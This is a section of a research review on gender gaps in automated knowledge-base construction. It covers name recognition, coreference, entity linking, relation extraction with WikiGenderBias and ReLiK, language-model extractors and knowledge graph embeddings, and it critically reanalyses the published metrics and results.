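### Language models as recognisers

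In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models. They trained most of the models on hospital notes with American names and then tested them on names typical of other countries. They conclude that there was no disparity between women's and men's names.

Their detailed results support this for the largest model they tested on both, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which found 98% or 99% of the names in every group. The six smaller Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, did consistently worse on some women's names. Their recall on British names was 90% to 92% for women and 95% or 96% for men, and the gap on French names was four to six points. Five of the six did slightly better on Chinese women's names than on Chinese men's names.

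A five-point gap would only lower women's share of the facts from 20% to about 19%, but the test may understate the problem for knowledge bases. The models only had to flag a word as identifying information, which includes cities, so a model that mistook the name "Charlotte" for the city would still have passed.

Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, asked 12 language models to find personal information in two-sentence texts. The baseline was 100 popular American boys' names and 100 girls' names. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek R1 found 99.6% of these names. Even if every miss had been a girl's name, they would have found 99.2% of the girls' names, so any gender gap was very small.

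The models did much worse on names that differ by one letter from a word for something other than a person, such as the Brazilian name Albanir, which resembles "Albania". GPT-4o found 69% of these names, while two later models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, found 92% to 93%. The problem that Mehrabi and colleagues found with common American names has therefore largely disappeared in strong language models. Pham and colleagues do not compare women and men among the unusual names, where a gender gap could still exist.

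### Pronouns and occupations

The best-known tests of coreference use sentences about occupations. In "The farmer visited the librarian and asked him about the library hours", "him" refers to the librarian. A system that associates librarians with women may choose the farmer instead. WinoBias, a test from 2018, pairs sentences like this with versions in which the pronoun fits the stereotype. The bias score is the accuracy on the stereotypical sentences minus the accuracy on the others.

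Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, ran WinoBias on five open language models. The score was 29.2 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 16.0 for a Mistral model with 24 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score fell with size, from 20.0 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.5 at 14 billion and 6.7 at 32 billion. Adding mistakes typical of English learners to the text generally raised the scores.

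Errors of this kind would remove more facts about some women than about others. A system might lose more facts about female engineers and male nurses than about female nurses and male engineers. The knowledge base would then show women and men in more stereotypical jobs than the articles do. This would widen the description gap even if overall recall were the same for both genders.

The size of the effect in Wikipedia is unclear. WinoBias sentences contain two unnamed people and are ambiguous by design, while most uses of "she" in a woman's biography refer to its subject. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, warns against generalising from WinoBias to real uses. It adds that newer models' training data may include the sentences, which could inflate the models' scores.

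Results also vary between tests and languages. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how well models' confidence in a pronoun matched their accuracy. GPT-J-6B was among the fairest models on WinoBias, but on Winogender, a similar test, the mismatch was much larger for female pronouns. This could matter for systems that accept only high-confidence facts. In German, *GRUFF* (2026) found that the occupations a model associated with a pronoun differed substantially between models and even between grammatical cases.

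### Linking to little-known people

Entity linkers tend to do better on well-documented people, places and things. In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) tested Cultural Pangea, a leading model for linking names in texts with images, in five Asian languages. It chose the right Wikipedia article 81.1% of the time, but its accuracy was 37 points lower for the 5% of entities with the fewest statements in Wikidata.

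Other linkers have the same weakness to different degrees. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) found that GENRE and mGENRE, which generate the name of the matching entry, favoured popular entities the most, while ReFinED, which was designed for rare entities, showed the least bias. In *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025), one of the leading tools found only about 15% of the little-known entities.

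It is unclear whether this puts women at a disadvantage. Field and colleagues found that articles about women were available in fewer languages than articles about similar men, but Wagner and colleagues had found that women with articles were slightly more notable on average than men with articles. A small difference in documentation would also have little effect overall. If 7% of the women in a text and 5% of the men were in the poorly documented group, a linker with Cultural Pangea's accuracy would do less than one percentage point worse on women than on men.

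Newer methods reduce the problem. Pengpun and colleagues gave a language model a search tool for Wikipedia and let it reason over the results before choosing an article. The model was 87.9% accurate overall, and on the rarest entities it beat Cultural Pangea by up to 23.3 points. Search without reasoning helped with rare entities but could lower overall accuracy.

Editors have already done much of the linking in Wikipedia articles, so software can often follow their links and has to guess only where they have not added one.

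Linking is also harder when women changed their surnames on marriage. If one article mentions "Marta Lindqvist" and another "Marta Ek", a linker has to recognise that they are the same person. This could lower recall even for well-documented women, but testing it would require comparing women who changed their names with women who did not.

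## The first test of relation extraction, on Wikipedia sentences

After software has linked "Marta Lindqvist" and "Jonas Ek" to the right records, it still has to work out that the sentence about 1958 describes a marriage. Gaut, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of whether software does this equally well for women and men, in *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Relation Extraction*. This is the published version of the paper with the example of Beatrice and Ben, who are both engineers, though only Ben's occupation is recorded.

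The test covers only the last step of extraction. Each sentence comes with its two entities already marked, so a system cannot miss a fact by mistaking a woman named Charlotte for the city. Any gender gap in the results would add to the gaps from recognising and linking names.

### The sentences and the systems

Gaut and colleagues built WikiGenderBias, a dataset of more than 45,000 Wikipedia sentences about women and men whose facts are in DBpedia. It covers four relations: spouse, birth date, birthplace and "hypernym" (the general type a person belongs to). In DBpedia the hypernym is usually an occupation, so Lindqvist's would be "engineer".

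The two birth relations are a useful comparison because editors have little reason to write about dates and places of birth differently for women and men, though they may well do so for marriages and careers. A system that did worse on women in all four relations would probably have a general problem, such as with women's names or the word "she". If it did worse only on marriages, the cause would more likely be how people write about marriages or what the system had learned about them.

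The training labels came from distant supervision, so they contain errors such as a "spouse" label on the sentence about Lindqvist and Ek's footbridge. People checked the labels by hand in the test set, which held about 10% of the sentences. Without this check, a system that correctly found no marriage in the footbridge sentence would be marked wrong. If women's articles mention husbands in passing more often, such false errors would be more common for women, and the test could show a recall gap that doesn't exist.

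The test set is also balanced by gender. In a random sample of Wikipedia's biographies, only about a fifth of the people would be women, so the estimate of recall would be much less precise for women than for men. Balancing avoids this, but it also makes a system's overall accuracy on the test set differ from its accuracy on Wikipedia as a whole.

The systems were eight versions of OpenNRE, a popular open-source program for relation extraction with neural networks. Each version paired one of four kinds of network for processing a sentence with one of two ways of pooling several sentences about the same pair of entities. One gives every sentence equal weight. The other learns to give more weight to sentences that seem to express the relation, which should limit the harm from wrong labels like the one on the footbridge sentence.

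### Recall, F1 and equality of opportunity

A system can raise its recall simply by answering "spouse" more often, at the price of more false marriages. Researchers therefore also look at precision, the share of a system's answers that are correct, and combine the two in a single number called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of precision and recall. A system with a precision of .90 and a recall of .81 has an F1 of .853.

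The other standard in the study is equality of opportunity, an idea from research on fairness in machine learning. A system meets it for a given relation if

P(system outputs the relation | the sentence states it, woman) = P(system outputs the relation | the sentence states it, man)

Each side of the equation is a recall, so equality of opportunity for "spouse" means a recall gap of zero on marriages.

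Demographic parity, a common alternative, would be a poor standard for extraction because it would require the system to output "spouse" equally often for women and men. If 40% of the sentences about women and 20% of those about men state a marriage, a system that makes no mistakes will output "spouse" twice as often for women and so fail demographic parity. Equality of opportunity measures the system against what the text states, so it suits a test of whether extraction changes a gap already in the text.

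### The result for marriages

In the study's main model, recall on marriages was 5.8 percentage points higher for men than for women, and F1 was .041 higher. The gaps for the other three relations were small and changed sign between versions of the system.

Lower recall for women does not seem to explain the whole F1 gap of .041 for marriages. If precision were 90% for both genders, recall of 81.0% for women and 86.8% for men would give F1 scores of .853 and .884, a gap of only .031. For equal precision to produce a gap of .041, precision would have to be about one and a half times as high as recall. More likely, the system's answers about women's marriages were also wrong somewhat more often.

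How much of the result could be due to chance depends on the number of test sentences for each relation. If the roughly 4,500 sentences were spread evenly, there would be about 560 for each combination of gender and relation. With recall around 85%, the margin of error on a difference between women and men would be about plus or minus four percentage points. A gap of 5.8 points is slightly larger than that, but a gap of one or two points could easily be noise. Pooling sentences about the same couple would leave fewer cases and widen the margin. The eight versions also aren't independent tests, because all were tested on the same sentences, and a few dozen awkwardly written ones about women's marriages could lower the results of all eight.

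In their abstract, Gaut and colleagues report a difference for spouse and occupation, but none for birth date or birthplace. The support for occupation is weak. The average F1 gap over the four relations is about .016, for a total of about .064. Spouse accounts for .041 of this, leaving about .023 for the other three relations together. The gap for occupation is therefore at most a little over half the gap for spouse, and that is only if the two birth relations showed no gap at all. So the example of the engineers Beatrice and Ben illustrates the less well supported finding. A better example would be two married people for whom only Ben's spouse is recorded.

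### Two scores for comparing systems

To compare whole systems, Gaut and colleagues condensed the results into two scores. The disparity score is the average difference in F1 between women and men:

disparity score = average over the relations of |F1 for men − F1 for women|

For the principal model this is .064 / 4, or .016. The second score, the performance parity score, rewards systems that are both accurate and even:

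performance parity score = average F1 − disparity score

With an average F1 of .886, the principal model's performance parity score works out at .870.

The disparity formula as printed contains an extra factor of one half. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and put their measures into a common notation. In that notation, the disparity score adds up the differences between pairs of groups and divides by the number of groups. Two groups form only one pair, so the division halves the difference, and the principal model would score .008 instead of the reported .016, which matches the plain average. Layegh, Payberah and Matskin, in *IntersectionRE*, later applied the score to more than two groups and divided by the number of pairs, which removes the extra factor. The factor would not change a ranking by disparity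 alone, but it would change the performance parity score, which subtracts the disparity from F1.

Both scores omit information that matters for a knowledge base. The average of .016 looks harmless because it spreads the one sizeable gap, for marriages, over four relations. The marriage gap is more than twice as large. Using absolute values also hides which gender the system favours. A system that favours men by .02 on marriages and women by .02 on occupations gets the same score as one that favours men by .02 on both, but only the second leaves women's records worse overall.

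The performance parity score also gives equal weight to a point of accuracy and a point of disparity. A system with an average F1 of .90 and a disparity of .05 scores .85, which beats a system with an F1 of .84 and no disparity. Somebody building a database of biographies might reasonably prefer the system with no disparity.

Layegh and colleagues argue for these scores because the usual definitions of fairness assume a single yes-or-no answer, whereas relation extraction involves many relations, some of them rare. Applying such a definition to each rare relation can produce unstable estimates. With four relations, however, it is easy to show each one separately, and the separate results are more informative than the average.

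### What the gap does to the records

A recall gap of 5.8 points would have little effect on women's share of the recorded marriages. If recall were 85.0% for women and 90.8% for men, a share of 20% in the text would become 19.0% in the output.

Because articles about women mention spouses more often, the same recall gap would shrink that difference in the extracted records, lowering the ratio of women's to men's recorded marriages by about 6%. It would do so only by leaving out true facts about women. The system would miss 1,500 of every 10,000 marriages stated in women's articles, compared with 920 of every 10,000 in men's. Anyone who judged the system only by how similar the women's and men's records look would count those 580 additional omissions as an improvement. If the articles stated women's and men's occupations equally often, a similar recall gap for occupation would create a difference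 in the records that the articles didn't have.

Marriage runs both ways, so if the system finds (Marta Lindqvist, spouse, Jonas Ek) in her article, a knowledge base can fill in his record too. Studies of links between biographies suggest that wives' articles mention their husbands more reliably than husbands' articles mention their wives. When the system misses a marriage in a wife's article, her husband's record may therefore lack it too. In a database that fills in both records, the recall gap would also leave some marriages out of men's records, and the dampening would be weaker than the 6% above.

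### Whether the fault lies in the model

Gaut and colleagues caution that the gaps may not come from the model itself. Their test cannot distinguish bias in the model from a difference in how hard the sentences are. It measures what Czarnowska and colleagues call group fairness, by comparing results on one set of examples about women with results on a different set about men. The two sets can also differ in sentence length, vocabulary and the number of other people mentioned.

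The alternative is counterfactual fairness, which compares versions of the same sentence. A researcher could change "She married the architect Jonas Ek in 1958" to "He married the architect Johanna Ek in 1958" and run both through the system. If the system found the marriage only in the second version, the cause would have to be the pronoun or the first name, since the rest of the sentence is the same. If it found both or neither, the gap in the original test would have to come from differences between the sentences people write about women and men. Sun and Peng ran this kind of check on their event detector and found that swapping names made little difference. Their task and model were different, but the result is some reason to consider the sentences a plausible cause of the gap.

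A shortage of examples explains the gap less convincingly for marriages than it would for other facts. Kraft and Usbeck point out that the result contrasts with the make-up of WikiGenderBias, where spouse sentences are more frequent for women. If the system did badly on women mainly because it had seen too few examples of them, one would expect the largest gap in the relations where those examples were scarcest, such as occupation. The largest gap was in the spouse relation, which articles about women mention most.

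Wrong training labels could explain this. When an article mentions a woman's husband in sentences that aren't about their marriage, such as ones about moving house or founding a company together, distant supervision wrongly labels those sentences "spouse". If this happens more often in women's articles than in men's, a larger share of the women's training examples would be wrong, and the system would learn less from them about how a woman's marriage is usually phrased. More examples would then not help much. The study did not test this explanation, but people could check a sample of the training sentences and compare the share of wrong labels for women and men.

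### Balancing the training data

Gaut and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps. Their simplest method was to remove sentences from the training data until there were as many about women as about men. The disparity score fell from .016 to .010, but average F1 also fell, from .886 to .860.

Balancing lowered F1 by .026 but the disparity by only .006, so the performance parity score, the study's own combined measure, fell from .870 to .850. Kraft and Usbeck nevertheless describe balancing as the only remedy that reduced bias without lowering performance.

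The system was also less accurate for women after balancing. On a balanced test set, average F1 lies roughly midway between the women's average and the men's, and the two averages cannot differ by more than the disparity score. The women's average was therefore at least about .878 before balancing (.886 minus half of .016) and at most about .865 afterwards (.860 plus half of .010). It fell by at least about .013, whichever gender the individual gaps favoured, and a similar calculation gives the same minimum for men. Balancing brought the two groups' results closer together by lowering both. These are averages over four relations, so women's results for marriages could have improved while others fell.

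Some of the loss may come from less training data. Training on a random sample of the same size, without balancing, would show how much. Layegh and colleagues later tried to avoid the problem by adding synthetic sentences about under-represented groups instead of deleting real ones.

Balancing also equalised the number of sentences, not the number of people. If each woman's article supplied more usable sentences than each man's, the same number of sentences would come from fewer women. The system would then train on a narrower range of women's names, careers and marriages than of men's. Equal totals do not guarantee equal numbers within each relation either. Most of the marriage sentences could be about women and most of the occupation sentences about men.

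### Swapping words and adjusting word vectors

The second remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, adds copies of the training sentences with the gendered words swapped. The copy of "She married the architect Jonas Ek" begins "He married", and "her husband" becomes "his wife". With both versions in the training data, "she" and "husband" are less predictive of any particular relation.

However, the copies keep the structure of the originals. If editors describe women's marriages in longer or more complicated sentences, swapping pronouns adds no new examples of how they do it. If the names stay the same, a copy may also refer to Marta Lindqvist as "he", which trains the system to ignore a connection between names and pronouns that it may need to follow a real article.

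The third remedy changes the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a neural network. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "nurse" may end up closer to "she" than to "he". The method, known as hard debiasing, first finds a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he". For a word that should be neutral, it then removes the part of the vector that points in that direction:

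new vector = v − (v · g) g

Here v is the word's vector, g is the gender direction scaled to length one, and v · g measures how far v points along g. In an invented two-dimensional example, the vector for "engineer" is (0.6, −0.3) and the gender direction is (0, 1), so the new vector is (0.6, 0). "Engineer" is now equally close to "she" and "he" along that direction, and the rest of its meaning is unchanged.

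There was little reason to expect that adjusting word vectors would close a gap in extraction. Czarnowska and colleagues cite a finding that bias measured in word vectors does not reliably correlate with bias in the tasks that use them, and adjusted vectors had not helped in the name recognition tests by Mishra and colleagues. The method also does not change the training sentences, so any difference in their wording or in the accuracy of their labels remains.

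Neither swapping words nor adjusting vectors reduced the gaps without harming performance. Gaut and colleagues conclude in their abstract that existing remedies harm relation extraction because the systems rely heavily on surface clues. The abstract also lists name anonymisation, which replaces names with neutral placeholders, but a later version of the paper reports no results for it.

If relation extractors rely on surface clues, that would explain why anonymisation might hurt their performance. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a newer kind of relation extractor did better when given only the two entities' names than when given only the rest of the sentence. Removing the names from such a system's input takes away its best evidence, but it would also remove a possible source of error, since a system that relies on names may output what is usually true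 of similar people instead of what the sentence says.

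## Tests on newer relation extraction systems

In *Dissecting Biases in Relation Extraction* (2024), Stranisci, Bassignana and colleagues tested a newer system than Gaut and colleagues had four years earlier. They covered a much wider range of facts, and used news as well as Wikipedia. They also measured gender gaps in the system's training data, so we can check whether the system does worst on the kinds of facts that this data seldom contained for women.

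### The system and its training data

The ReLiK system has two parts, a retriever and a reader (*ReLiK*, 2024). The retriever narrows a long list of relations to those a sentence might express. The reader then marks the names in the sentence and decides which shortlisted relations hold between them. For "Marta Lindqvist married the architect Jonas Ek in 1958", the shortlist might contain spouse, occupation and place of death, and the reader should output triples for the first two. Unlike the systems in the earlier test, ReLiK has to find the names itself, so it can also lose facts by missing a name.

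Stranisci and colleagues used three datasets. The largest is SREDFM, whose makers took sentences from Wikipedia, labelled them by distant supervision with Wikidata as the knowledge base, and then filtered out doubtful labels. *REDFM* (2023) describes the filter as a model trained on annotated examples to judge whether a text supports a triple. It should reject the label "spouse" for the sentence about the footbridge that Lindqvist and Ek designed. From the English part of SREDFM, Stranisci and colleagues kept the triples that involve at least one person, which left 2.48 million triples in 1.2 million training sentences.

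The second dataset, CrossRE, covers six subject areas, including politics, music and artificial intelligence. People labelled all of it by hand, but it has only 297 training sentences with 1,220 such triples. The third consists of 19,709 sentences from the *New York Times*, with labels from Freebase by distant supervision.

Each dataset has its own list of relations, so the researchers sorted all the relations into ten groups. Some groups are broader than their names suggest. In SREDFM, "position held" includes playing positions in sport as well as political offices, and "participated" includes winning awards. "Relationship" covers spouses, parents, children and siblings, but also business partners and students.

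The researchers took people's gender from their Wikidata records. If a dataset did not link a person to a record, they used the entity linker EntQA to supply the link. Women were 20.0% of the people in the SREDFM training data, 11.8% in CrossRE and 17.3% in the *New York Times* data.

The SREDFM figure is close to women's share of English Wikipedia biographies, so the automatic labelling seems to have carried over the biography gap almost unchanged. The CrossRE figure depends on very few people. Every rate the paper gives for women in CrossRE is a multiple of 1/55, which suggests that the training data contained only 55 women.

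### Two measures of bias in the output

The first measure, the minority recall gap, is recall on triples involving women minus recall on triples involving men. A gap of −0.17 means recall was 17 percentage points lower for women. The researchers calculated it only for groups of relations that appeared at least ten times.

The second measure, the false positive balance, concerns errors. A false positive is a triple that the system outputs but the answer key does not contain. The text of the paper defines the balance as:

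false positive balance = women's share of the people in false positives − women's share of the people in the test data

If women are 20% of the people in the test data and 16.5% of the people in the false positives, the balance is −3.5 percentage points. The caption of the results table instead gives the baseline as women's share of the people in the system's correct triples. The two baselines would differ if the system found facts about women less often than facts about men, so it is unclear what the published figures measure.

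Stranisci and colleagues interpret a negative balance as a bias against women, because they take a positive one to show that the system tends to recognise women. This interpretation is doubtful, because a system that output nothing about women would get the same score as one that never made a mistake about them. Neither would have any women among its false positives, so if women were 20% of the test data, both would score −20, although only the second would add true facts to women's records. The recall gap is therefore a better guide to what a knowledge base would lose.

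### Training data and recall compared

The paper reports the gaps in the training data and the recall gaps separately. The table below compares them for SREDFM, using a new calculation made for this report from the published figures. The last column shows whether the recall gap would make the difference between women and men larger or smaller in the output than in the text, assuming the text resembles the training data.

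| Group of relations | Triples per woman | Triples per man | Women's rate divided by men's | Recall gap (women minus men) | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 0.215 | 0.124 | 1.73 | +0.07 | Larger |
| Contributions to works | 0.475 | 0.280 | 1.70 | +0.03 | Larger |
| Dates | 0.926 | 1.038 | 0.89 | +0.03 | Smaller |
| Places | 0.368 | 0.469 | 0.78 | −0.09 | Larger |
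| Membership | 0.164 | 0.210 | 0.78 | −0.12 | Larger |
| Field of work | 0.291 | 0.388 | 0.75 | +0.05 | Smaller |
| Participation in events | 0.049 | 0.088 | 0.56 | −0.07 | Larger |
| Positions held | 0.038 | 0.091 | 0.42 | −0.17 | Larger |

In six of the eight groups, recall was higher for the gender that had more triples per person in the training data. In the other two, dates and field of work, men had more triples but recall was higher for women. Two further groups, languages and being the topic of a work, appeared too rarely to measure a recall gap.

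The effect is largest for positions held. The paper gives only the gap in recall, but if recall were 58% for women and 75% for men, the output would contain 0.022 positions per woman and 0.068 per man. The women's rate would fall from 42% of the men's in the text to 32% in the output. If 20% of the people in the text were women, their share of all recorded positions would fall from 9.5% to 7.5%. The system would widen the gap, but most of the imbalance would already be in the text.

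The system would also widen the gap in relationships, which biographies describe 1.7 times as often for women as for men. Because its recall is 77% for women and 70% for men, the ratio would rise to 1.9 in the extracted data.

If the recall differences are real, these examples show that the system amplifies the gaps. There are several reasons to doubt that they are, one being that the paper reports statistical significance only for the training data. The researchers drew 100 women and 100 men at random, averaged the number of triples per person in each group, and repeated this ten times. They compared the ten averages for women with the ten for men. In the text, they list two differences in SREDFM as significant: men had more triples about places, and women had more about relationships. They do not list positions held, although that row is the most lopsided in the table. The large difference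 for contributions to works was not significant either, perhaps because a few prolific directors and performers account for many of the triples.

The paper reports no significance test for the recall gaps. The SREDFM test set has 6,474 triples. If they are distributed like the training data, only about 18 of them concern positions held by women. With recall near 70%, the margin of error on the gap for positions would be about 22 percentage points, which is larger than the 17-point gap itself. Only the gaps for places and membership would exceed their margins of error, and not by much. It is unclear whether the researchers also counted the validation data. If they did, there would be about 56 triples on positions held by women, and the margin for positions would shrink to about 13 points.

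The overall pattern is also only moderately strong evidence. If the directions of the recall gaps were random, at least six of eight would match the training data about 14% of the time. The sizes of the gaps fit better, with a correlation of about 0.76 between the recall gap and the logarithm of the ratio in the fourth column. Eight unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong about 3% of the time. That calculation treats the eight groups as independent, although the same people and sentences appear in several of them.

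Even a real gap may come from differences between the men's and women's jobs rather than from the imbalance in the training data. If the men's "positions held" are often playing positions, as in Wikipedia's infoboxes, and the women's are mostly political offices, the two recall figures measure different tasks. Articles about footballers often use the standard phrase "plays as a goalkeeper", but articles can describe a minister's career in many ways. The system could therefore do worse on women's positions even if it treated women and men in the same job alike. Results for each original relation would help settle this, but many of those relations are too rare to give reliable figures.

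The SREDFM labels used as the answer key could also distort the comparison, because they come from distant supervision. Any wrong labels that the filter missed would lower measured recall, and these errors may be more common for one gender.

The other two datasets do not clearly repeat the pattern. Across them, seven groups of relations have both a difference in the training data and a recall gap, and the two favor the same gender in only four. In the *New York Times* data, the relationship group contains only parent-child relations. Women had 2.7 times as many of these triples per person as men, but recall for women was 17 points lower. In CrossRE, the paper reports that men had significantly more relationships, with 0.098 per man and 0.036 per woman. If the training data contained 55 women, the rate for women amounts to two triples.

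Results for family relations on Wikipedia sentences also conflict. Recall was lower for women's marriages in the earlier test but higher for women's relationships in this one. The difference in scope may explain this. The paper includes people who are either the subject or the object of a triple, so a marriage between a woman and a man seems to count towards recall for both women and men. Such marriages cannot produce a gap, so the higher recall for women would have to come from other relationships.

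### Pre-training on Wikipedia and balancing by gender

A small dataset such as CrossRE gives a system few examples to learn from, so researchers often pre-train the system on a larger dataset before training it on the small one. Stranisci and colleagues pre-trained on SREDFM. They also made a version of SREDFM with roughly equal numbers of triples about women and men, and tested whether pre-training on it would reduce bias.

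They also tracked people from the Global South, which they defined as former colonies that score below 0.8 on the Human Development Index. The index combines income, health and education. People born in these countries made up 18.9% of those with a known birthplace in SREDFM, 10.0% in CrossRE and 12.2% in the *New York Times* data.

The table gives the false positive balance in percentage points.

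| Group and pre-training | SREDFM | CrossRE | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, no pre-training | – | −2.2 | +5.6 |
| Women, SREDFM | −3.5 | −5.8 | +0.6 |
| Women, balanced SREDFM | −2.9 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| Global South, no pre-training | – | −8.3 | −2.1 |
| Global South, SREDFM | −1.7 | −6.7 | −1.6 |
| Global South, balanced SREDFM | −0.3 | −9.9 | −5.9 |

Pre-training on SREDFM lowered women's share of the false positives on both of the other datasets. The paper describes this as amplifying the bias in CrossRE and reducing it in the *New York Times* data, because only the *New York Times* score moved closer to zero. The text twice gives that score as +0.06, but the table and a conference poster by Stranisci and colleagues both give +0.6, so +0.06 is probably a misprint.

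Pre-training raised the system's F1 on CrossRE from .447 to .520. On the *New York Times* data, which already had plenty of examples, F1 fell slightly, from .893 to .885.

To balance SREDFM, the researchers kept every triple that involved a woman and added triples about men until the numbers were about equal. This left 836,638 examples, roughly a third of the original number of triples. The balance for women moved slightly closer to zero on all three datasets. As in the earlier test, balancing reduced accuracy, and F1 on SREDFM fell from .711 to .648. But after further training on the other two datasets, the system pre-trained on the balanced version scored .521 on CrossRE and .898 on the *New York Times* data, slightly better than with the full version.

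For people from the Global South, balancing the pre-training data by gender improved the score on SREDFM but worsened it on the other two datasets, from −6.7 to −9.9 on CrossRE and from −1.6 to −5.9 on the *New York Times* data. The paper's text understates this side effect because it compares the balanced version with no pre-training at all, which scored −8.3 and −2.1. When it discusses the benefits for women, it uses the proper comparison, with pre-training on the full data.

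Stranisci and colleagues suggest that the side effect arose because balancing reduced the share of people from the Global South in SREDFM from 18.9% to 16.9%. That could be part of the reason, but it does not explain why the score on SREDFM itself improved. Birthplace was also missing for 31% of the people in SREDFM. The paper gives a single score for each setting and does not indicate how much the scores would vary if the researchers retrained the system.

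A more basic problem is that all of these results use the false positive balance, which can move closer to zero without the system finding more true facts about women. The paper gives recall gaps for only one version of the system on each dataset, so we do not know whether balanced training helped with women's positions, the facts on which recall was furthest behind.

### Language models as extractors

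ReLiK learns relations from labelled examples. A large language model can extract triples by following written instructions, so it does not need distant supervision, which introduces wrong labels. The model could still have gender gaps, for example because of what it learned from its original training text.

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether language models extract facts from biographies equally well for women and men. Recent tests have mostly measured accuracy, coverage or cost.

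The lack of such a test matters because language models now extract facts for knowledge bases on a large scale. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Apple has used regularly since May 2025. It has processed more than 9 million Wikipedia pages and added 19 million facts. When somebody edits a page, the system gives a language model the text and a list of relations that suit the type of entity. A second model checks whether the text supports each extracted fact, and a final step ranks the candidates and removes conflicts. Hand-written rules still process infoboxes.

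The reported precision is 98.8%, up from 91% for the first model's raw output. Every week, a team checks about 2,000 randomly chosen triples, and the system must stay at or above 95% to remain in use. These checks can catch false facts, but they cannot detect a recall gap. A system that missed a third of women's marriages and a tenth of men's could still pass every week, because the missing marriages would never be in the sample.

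Two of the system's design choices could affect women and men differently. The system picks the relations for each type of entity partly by how common they are in the existing knowledge base. If most of the people in it are men, relations that are common mainly in women's records could rank too low to be chosen. The final step favours values that appear in several sources. Field and colleagues found that articles about women were available in fewer languages than similar articles about men, so facts about women might have fewer sources to confirm them. Khorshidi and colleagues do not report results by gender, so these effects are only possibilities.

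The political science study *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on recall. It tested language models on the same online encyclopedia articles that trained research assistants had used to record the careers of 197 Chinese officials. The two best models, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-2.5-Flash, found 9 to 10 percentage points more of the true career events than the assistants had. Higher recall leaves less room for a large gender gap, although a smaller one could remain.

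Zhu and colleagues also had models extract biographies of 398 politicians from the United States and other wealthy countries. Using Wikipedia pages alone, the models scored an F1 of .886 on basic details such as date of birth but only .565 on relatives. The answer key included facts from other websites, so the Wikipedia pages may not have stated some of the facts the models missed. Still, family facts were the least complete, and they are where articles about women and men differ most clearly. The paper does not compare results for women and men, although the researchers could do so without collecting new data because the extracted records include each politician's gender.

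Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, used GPT-5.1 to extract factual claims from 300 pairs of Wikipedia biographies of women. Each pair covered the same woman in English and in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani. The English articles yielded 31 claims on average and the other-language articles 89, so a system that processed only English would miss most of what Wikipedia contains about these women. The ratio is not typical, because the researchers chose women with fuller articles in the other language. The study also cannot show whether English articles leave out more about women than about men, because it had no comparable set of men.

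*Wikontic* (2025) describes another approach, in which language models extract triples from text and then check them against Wikidata's rules on which types of entity a relation can connect. This should catch errors such as listing a person as someone's birthplace, but it would not reveal facts that the models never extracted.

Researchers could use WikiGenderBias, the dataset from the earlier test, for a first test of language models. If a model found about 90% of the facts and the sentences were spread evenly over the four relations, the margin of error on each gender gap would be about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap as large as the original one for marriages. Researchers would need to check whether the sentences were in the models' training data. They would also need new data for positions held, which WikiGenderBias does not cover.

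## Predicting missing facts from existing ones

Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021) found in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased* that 30% of the nine million people in Wikidata in March 2021 had no recorded occupation. Link prediction tries to guess such missing triples from the pattern of existing ones. Unlike an extraction system, it doesn't use text about the person, so a guess about a woman's occupation rests partly on what the knowledge base records about other people, most of whom are men.

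### How gender can shift a guess

The program represents every entity and relation as a vector, or embedding, much as neural networks represent words. In TransE, a simple and popular method from 2013, the vectors for a true triple should satisfy

head + relation ≈ tail

A triple's score is the negative of the distance between its two sides, so a smaller distance means a better score. Training starts with random vectors and adjusts them until true triples score higher than false ones. The program makes the false triples by swapping random entities into true ones. To fill in a missing fact, it scores every candidate and ranks them.

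Suppose Marta Lindqvist's record lacked an occupation. Real vectors often have 100 or more numbers, but this example uses two. If her vector is (0.4, 1.0) and the vector for the relation "occupation" is (0, 1.0), their sum is (0.4, 2.0). That sum is 0.7 away from "engineer" at (−0.3, 2.0) and 0.1 away from "teacher" at (0.3, 2.0), so the program guesses that she is a teacher.

A man's record might be identical except for gender. His vector plus the relation "sex or gender" has to land near "male" instead of "female", so training might put his vector at (−0.4, 1.0), which is 0.1 away from "engineer" and 0.7 away from "teacher". He is closer to "engineer" because most of the recorded engineers were men and training pulled the vector for "engineer" towards them, without anyone writing a rule that men are engineers.

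### Looking for gender in the vectors

Bourli (2021), in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, trained TransE and a variant, TransH, on 16.4 million Wikidata triples. One test completed the analogy "female is to x as male is to y" by searching for pairs of occupations whose vectors differ in the same direction as those for "female" and "male". The best TransE pairs were "model" and "film director", and "model" and "engineer". In earlier work by Bourli and Pitoura, the best pair was "fashion model" and "businessperson", but Kraft and Usbeck note that other high-ranking pairs were less stereotypical. The test always produces a best pair, so one striking pair is weak evidence.

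Bourli also used projection, which measures how far an occupation's vector points along the line between "male" and "female". With TransE, the most male occupations were bishop, antiquarian and archbishop, and the most female were softball player, netballer and glamour model. With TransH, the most male were footballer and politician, and the most female were actor and singer.

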